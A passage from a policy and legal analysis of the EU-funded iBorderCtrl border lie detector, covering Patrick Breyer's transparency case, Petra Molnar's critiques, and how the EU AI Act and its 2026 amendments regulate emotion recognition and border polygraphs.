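The agency gave reasons besides trade secrets. By Breyer's account, its lawyer told the court that democratic control of research funding was unnecessary because the project concerned development, not use. The agency also feared that critical comments taken out of context could harm the reputations of the companies and institutions involved, and it said that a project's methods did not need scientific recognition to receive EU funding. Yet the Commission had claimed in 2019 that a technical review had confirmed the scientific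 assumptions behind ADDS, "including the statistical significance" of the system. It refused to release the evaluation, and the developers' 2018 paper contains no significance test that could be used to check the claim.

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, gave Breyer a partial victory on 15 December 2021. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the case, the agency was wrong not to rule on his request for documents about the project's authorisation, and wrong to withhold discussion of general questions unrelated to the consortium's particular design. The agency therefore had to release general material on the ethics and legality of such technology, but it could keep back assessments of iBorderCtrl itself. The judges found no overriding public interest in disclosing those assessments, partly because EU rules already required the consortium to publish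 its results.

They also ordered Breyer to pay some of the costs. During the case, he had obtained the full text of a partly redacted document and put it online. His web page describes a previously redacted communications plan that dealt with the legal changes the system would need. The consortium planned to approach members of the European Parliament, the Commission and border authorities "to foster such legal reforms". Breyer calls this the misuse of research money for lobbying. The plan does not show how far the consortium went in promoting these changes.

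The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal on 7 September 2023 but corrected the General Court on two points, according to *Breyer Case*, an analysis by the law firm De Bandt. First, the public's own interest in access is not satisfied just because EU institutions and governments can request some confidential results. Second, a project's duty to respect fundamental rights does not justify presuming that it has done so. The corrections did not change the outcome because the General Court's decision also rested on other grounds.

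ARTICLE 19, which supported Breyer, was disappointed by the judgment but drew three useful principles from it. An agency may withhold the tools and technologies developed in a project, but not everything about the project. A project's results are not automatically trade secrets, and the public may ask for documents while research is still under way.

The ruling kept secret the information that a person wrongly flagged by ADDS would most want to see. Breyer lists the consortium's assessment of false positives and false negatives and the safeguards against them, its handling of profiling and stigma, and its analysis of the laws that applied to the system. The public paid for the lie detector but could not learn how its makers had judged its risks. The ruling concerned a research project, so a court might decide differently if a government used such a tool to turn people away.

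### Was iBorderCtrl the wrong target?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the attention to iBorderCtrl comes from people who share Molnar's politics. An essay in Bot Populi, an online magazine on technology and social justice, examines 92 studies of AI and migration in the EU from 2016 to 2025 and finds that 25 cite iBorderCtrl, a system that its makers barely tested and no border force ever adopted. That is just over a quarter, though the essay later rounds it up to "nearly one-third". The essay calls the project an example of disregard for the dignity of non-citizens, but argues that scholars chose a target that was easy to condemn and paid too little attention to the system around it.

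The author argues that officials in that system were suspicious of migrants long before anyone automated it. They distrust what migrants tell them and trust documents more. One official can record a misspelled name as a "contradiction", and later officials then treat it as a fact. The case of Molnar's client fits this account better than it fits hers, because it involved no software.

The author also catalogued 62 claimed uses of AI in European migration systems and found that asylum applicants were the main targets. People applying to study or work mostly encounter tools that speed up routine approvals, while asylum applicants encounter tools that search their phones, guess their origin from a surname or scan their testimony for security concerns. Germany's asylum office uses DIAS, which identifies a speaker's dialect. Such a tool has a far more direct role in asylum cases than iBorderCtrl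 had. Verfassungsblog (2026) warns that people often describe DIAS as neutral and objective despite the danger to applicants' rights.

Molnar's early work is open to this criticism. Her 2019 article used iBorderCtrl as a leading example and concentrated on bias, privacy and secrecy, the three concerns that, according to the essay, turn a political problem into a technical one. By 2026 she had moved much closer to the essay's position. She now uses the term "border necrotechnics" for the automated systems, databases and surveillance that states and companies use to decide whose lives are expendable, who can be deported and whom to watch indefinitely. The term builds on the philosopher Achille Mbembe's idea of necropolitics, the power to expose some populations to death. Her main evidence comes from the Arizona desert, where researchers found that deaths rose sharply after the United States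 installed surveillance towers and people took more dangerous routes.

On this view, bias audits and safeguards don't address the problem because the deaths are not malfunctions. The essay reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy: "a more accurate suspicion machine is still a suspicion machine." Both trace today's borders to colonial rule and racial hierarchy and reject the idea that better software would make those borders just.

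Molnar and the essay's author differ on how much the technology matters. In describing Molnar's 2026 book, its publisher says that border tools "actively produce racialized suspicion", whereas the essay's author thinks the suspicion came first and the tools extend it. The essay's author also objects to discussing very different tools as if they were one thing. Molnar's new term covers desert towers, biometric databases and risk scores on several continents, so it is useful for describing a common purpose but of little use for understanding what any one tool does to a particular person.

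Molnar writes that reform will ultimately fail unless it confronts the logic of borders, but she still calls for a moratorium on border technologies that breach human rights and for an end to the trade secrecy that hides error rates from the people those errors harm. Those error rates could matter a great deal to someone contesting a refusal, even if the wider system is unjust.

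## The attempt to ban these tools in the EU AI Act

Molnar's most specific legal demands concern the EU's AI Act. The Act bans a short list of AI uses and permits a longer list of high-risk uses if developers and users meet requirements such as testing, data quality and human oversight. Between 2021 and 2024 the EU's institutions disagreed over which list should include software that reads travellers' faces, and Molnar was among the many people who campaigned for a ban.

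### The first draft and its critics

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classed polygraphs and tools that detect a person's emotional state as high-risk when police or migration authorities used them. The tools would be regulated, but the proposal did not ban emotion recognition in any setting. The Commission reasoned that people at borders are often vulnerable and depend on officials' decisions, which makes accuracy, fairness and transparency especially important there.

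In a joint opinion in June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on using AI to infer emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health care.

In *The AI Act*, Molnar and Chander (2022) addressed members of the European Parliament two weeks before their deadline for amendments. Sarah Chander was then a policy adviser at EDRi. She and Molnar wanted the Act to ban AI lie detectors in migration, along with the profiling of individuals from sensitive data, forecasts that help authorities push people back across a border, and remote biometric identification in public places. They wanted the debate to go "beyond reform" and towards abolishing technologies that hurt people, but they requested amendments to a law that would still allow many border tools.

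A month later, in *The EU's AI Act and its Human Rights Impacts*, a brief for the German Marshall Fund, Molnar (2022) set out three changes. The first was to ban the same practices, including "AI polygraphs". The second was to add more migration tools to the high-risk list, including biometric identification and border surveillance. The third was to bring the EU's large migration databases under the Act, because the Commission's draft would have exempted most AI components already running in them. Molnar presented these as the demands of a coalition she belonged to with EDRi, Access Now, Privacy International and others. She also gave the Commission some credit, since the high-risk label at least opened a discussion about regulating border technology.

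### How the border ban came and went

In February 2023 a group of organisations started the Protect Not Surveil campaign to press for better protection of migrants in the Act. Molnar's Refugee Law Lab was a member, alongside EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty International and others.

The campaigners had a success on 11 May 2023, when two parliamentary committees voted to ban AI systems that infer emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The full Parliament adopted that position on 14 June. The data protection authorities had asked for an even broader ban two years earlier, so the result should not be credited to Molnar, or even to the coalition alone.

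The Parliament's ban on border software that inferred emotions also left room for lie detectors. The same text kept "polygraphs and similar tools" on the high-risk list for migration authorities, which meant they were regulated rather than banned. The developers of ADDS denied relying on any theory of emotion, so they could have argued that it was a permitted polygraph. Molnar's own wording named polygraphs and so covered iBorderCtrl more clearly than the ban the Parliament voted for.

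National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, had never accepted a border ban. Their position of December 2022 followed the Commission in treating these tools as high-risk. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the ban on inferring emotions survived only for workplaces and education. When the Council announced the deal, it said its changes on policing were needed to preserve law enforcement's ability to use AI and to keep sensitive operational data confidential. These are general reasons for treating the police differently, and they do not explain why a border guard would need to know what a traveller feels.

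The Act's preamble makes the gap harder to justify. It bases the ban at work and in education on the doubtful science of emotion recognition and on the imbalance of power between the people who use it and the people they use it on. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* points out that the scientific doubts did not lead to a general ban. The imbalance of power is hardly smaller at a border, since an asylum seeker who has reached the crossing cannot choose another state's guards the way an employee can sometimes change jobs.

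After the Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, the coalition assessed it in EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, a statement on behalf of 15 organisations and three academics. Those organisations include the Refugee Law Lab, where Molnar works. The statement concludes that the Act "fails migrants" and notes that the emotion recognition ban leaves out "documented cases of AI lie detectors at borders". The coalition blames pressure from member states, police and the security industry.

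The statement is right about lie detectors but too pessimistic about some of the other provisions. The final high-risk list includes systems that detect, recognise or identify people for border control, except for checks on travel documents, although the statement says the list leaves out biometric identification systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a guide on the Commission's website, this covers live facial recognition at crossings and surveillance towers that alert patrols. The databases also lost their exemption, but they got a long deadline instead. The coalition therefore won part of its other two demands, but not the ban on AI polygraphs.

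### What the final text provides

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from a person's biometric data. Detecting a frown or a hand movement does not count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. ADDS turned movements into a score for deception. Lying involves an intention to mislead, so ADDS probably fits the definition, although its developers could dispute this.

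The ban is narrower than the definition. Article 5(1)(f), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers only to systems that "infer emotions", and only at work and in education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. A border force therefore normally may not use such software to monitor its own guards' emotions, but the article does not stop it from using the software on travellers.

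Two entries in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, apply to tools outside the ban. Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition in general, and point 7(a) covers "polygraphs or similar tools" that migration and border authorities use. The Service Desk's first example under point 7(a) is an AI system that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour during an airport interview and gives the guard a "credibility indicator". This closely resembles ADDS. Another example, software that judges whether an asylum seeker's story is plausible, is closer to Molnar's fears for refugees. It is also classed as high-risk, and is therefore lawful in principle.

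Both entries apply only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". The preamble adds that high-risk status does not make a system lawful under other rules, and gives polygraphs as one example. A border force would still need a legal basis for the interview and for processing the data. States also may not use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or the rule of non-refoulement.

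Travellers would have some right to know how these systems are used on them. Article 50 obliges anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, but it exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. A routine passport check is not a criminal investigation, but an authority might try to use the exemption for a tool that it also uses to detect crimes such as smuggling and document forgery. Under Article 86, a person who faces a decision with serious effects can ask what part a high-risk system played in it.

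Developers and public authorities must register most high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can consult, but entries for border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The coalition calls this an exemption from registration, which is not quite accurate, since the systems must still be registered. But the closed entries omit the system's inputs and logic and the summary of the authority's rights assessment. Patrick Breyer spent more than four years in court trying to get this kind of information about iBorderCtrl, and the Act would not have put it in the public register.

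### Would ADDS have passed?

Suppose the high-risk duties already applied and a company wanted to sell a border force the exact version of ADDS that O'Shea and colleagues described in 2018.

ADDS would almost certainly fail the data requirements in Article 10. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom an authority will use the system, and must take account of the setting. Thirty-two volunteers in a laboratory cannot represent the travellers at an EU land border. Developers must also examine their data for bias, and seven of the ten women in this sample were told to lie, which is an obvious flaw.

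More money would fix much of this. It could pay for a larger study, with thousands of people in groups balanced by sex, age and origin. Developers are allowed to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. Money would help less in establishing who is lying, because volunteers who lie on instruction risk nothing, and at a real crossing researchers could verify a surname or a hotel booking but often not the purpose of a journey.

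The accuracy duty is vaguer. Article 15 requires consistent performance and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions, but it sets no minimum. ADDS would probably fail here as well, because its results for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%, which does not show consistent performance. A better-funded team could measure and declare the accuracy properly, but the figure might still be poor. If it were near 60%, as it is for newer systems tested on unfamiliar people, a supervisor would have to decide whether that was appropriate for a border. Compliance also takes account of the state of the art, which could favour a weak tool if all the others are weak too.

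Human oversight would be the easiest duty to meet, at least on paper. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, interpret their output and override them. iBorderCtrl already left the decision to a guard, and a better version could add training and show the error rate beside each score. Guards would still have trouble interpreting the output, because a score out of 100 doesn't give them a reason for suspicion that they could check. The Act's strictest oversight rule, which requires two people to confirm a result, applies only to remote biometric identification.

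Under Article 27, the border force, not the developer, must carry out the rights assessment. Before first using the system, the force must describe who will be affected, what harm they may suffer, how staff will supervise the system and how people can complain. It could not have estimated the risk to different groups from the published work on ADDS, because the project never measured errors by group. A larger study could supply those figures. The force could then complete the assessment even if the error rates were high, because Article 27 requires it to assess the risks and notify a supervisory authority but does not require a favourable result before the system is used.

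ADDS as published would therefore probably fail the data and accuracy duties, and the border force could not have produced a sound rights assessment. A well-funded successor could meet the duties on oversight and rights assessment, and most of the data duties. Meeting the accuracy duty would depend on whether faces reveal lies reliably enough and on how strict the supervisor was.

### Does high-risk status keep bad tools out?

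Defenders of the high-risk category can point out that its rules would probably have kept ADDS, as published, out of regular use without a ban. The rules would also allow a better tool if one ever appeared, whereas a ban would exclude it regardless of the evidence.

Developers of polygraphs under point 7(a) assess their own products, but emotion recognition systems under point 1(c) must be assessed by an outside body unless the developer has applied official technical standards in full. If immigration authorities will use the system, that outside body is a public supervisor. A company could therefore avoid independent scrutiny before sale by successfully arguing that its lie detector did not infer emotions or intentions. Silent Talker's developers had already argued that it did not infer emotions.

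Critics object that regulating these tools makes them respectable. A contributor to Verfassungsblog argues that the Act puts lie detectors in the wrong category and should have banned all emotion recognition, because facial expressions have no link to inner states. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, since some systems do slightly better than chance, but the objection about respectability does not depend on it. A high-risk system that passes its assessment carries the CE mark, the same sign of conformity used on toys and medical devices. A lie detector with that mark would look like an approved product to a border agency, even if the approval came from the manufacturer.

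The Act also aims to guarantee the free movement of AI products, and it prevents member states from restricting their development, marketing and use unless it explicitly authorises the restriction. Because the Act classes border lie detectors as high-risk rather than banning them, this rule might prevent a country from outlawing their sale. The effect is limited, since the country could still refuse to buy them or give its guards no legal power to use them.

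The difference between regulating these tools as high-risk and banning them is clearest for trials like iBorderCtrl's. The Act exempts laboratory research, but not tests in real conditions. Article 60 allows developers to test high-risk systems on members of the public if a supervisory authority approves the plan, participants give informed consent and the developer can reverse the results. Tests normally last no more than six months. These rules could have allowed the test that The Intercept's reporter took at the Hungarian border. A ban would have made it illegal, because Article 60 does not override the prohibitions in Article 5. Molnar's objection to states using borders as a testing ground is therefore a reason to want a ban regardless of how accurate ADDS was.

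The high-risk duties would probably stop a careless developer, but they offer less protection against a careful developer whose product works poorly, especially if a supervisor accepted that a flag only leads to another check. Travellers would then depend on a judgment about what accuracy is appropriate, based on documents they cannot see.

### The rules in December 2026

The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which did not extend the ban to borders. The guidelines are not binding and could not have added a ban that the legislators had rejected. In one of their examples, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also concludes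 from the guidelines that the Act does not prohibit all emotion recognition.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and postpones the duties for the uses in Annex III, including border polygraphs, to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The duty to inform people about emotion recognition was not delayed and has applied since August 2026.

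The delay also gives authorities longer to introduce a lie detector under the old rules. If a border force put one into service in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, the high-risk duties would not apply until 2 August 2030, the same final deadline as in the original Act. Data protection law and fundamental rights would still apply in the meantime, and no EU border force is known to be planning to buy one.

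A separate transition period covers the EU's large databases, such as the Schengen Information System, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. AI components that go into service in them before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply, a date the Omnibus left unchanged. The later deadline matters little for lie detectors, which are not part of these databases, but more for risk scoring. Statewatch's *Cop out*, an investigation of the Act's security exemptions, reports that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, is building tools to profile and assess travellers.

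On 19 May 2026 the European Commission also opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which cover how to classify systems under the existing list. Border polygraphs are on that list, and banning them would require a change in the law.

The Omnibus reopened Article 5, which gave legislators an opportunity to make that change. The Parliament and the Council added two prohibitions, on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent and on those that create child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced. The legislators left the rule on emotion recognition unchanged from 2024.
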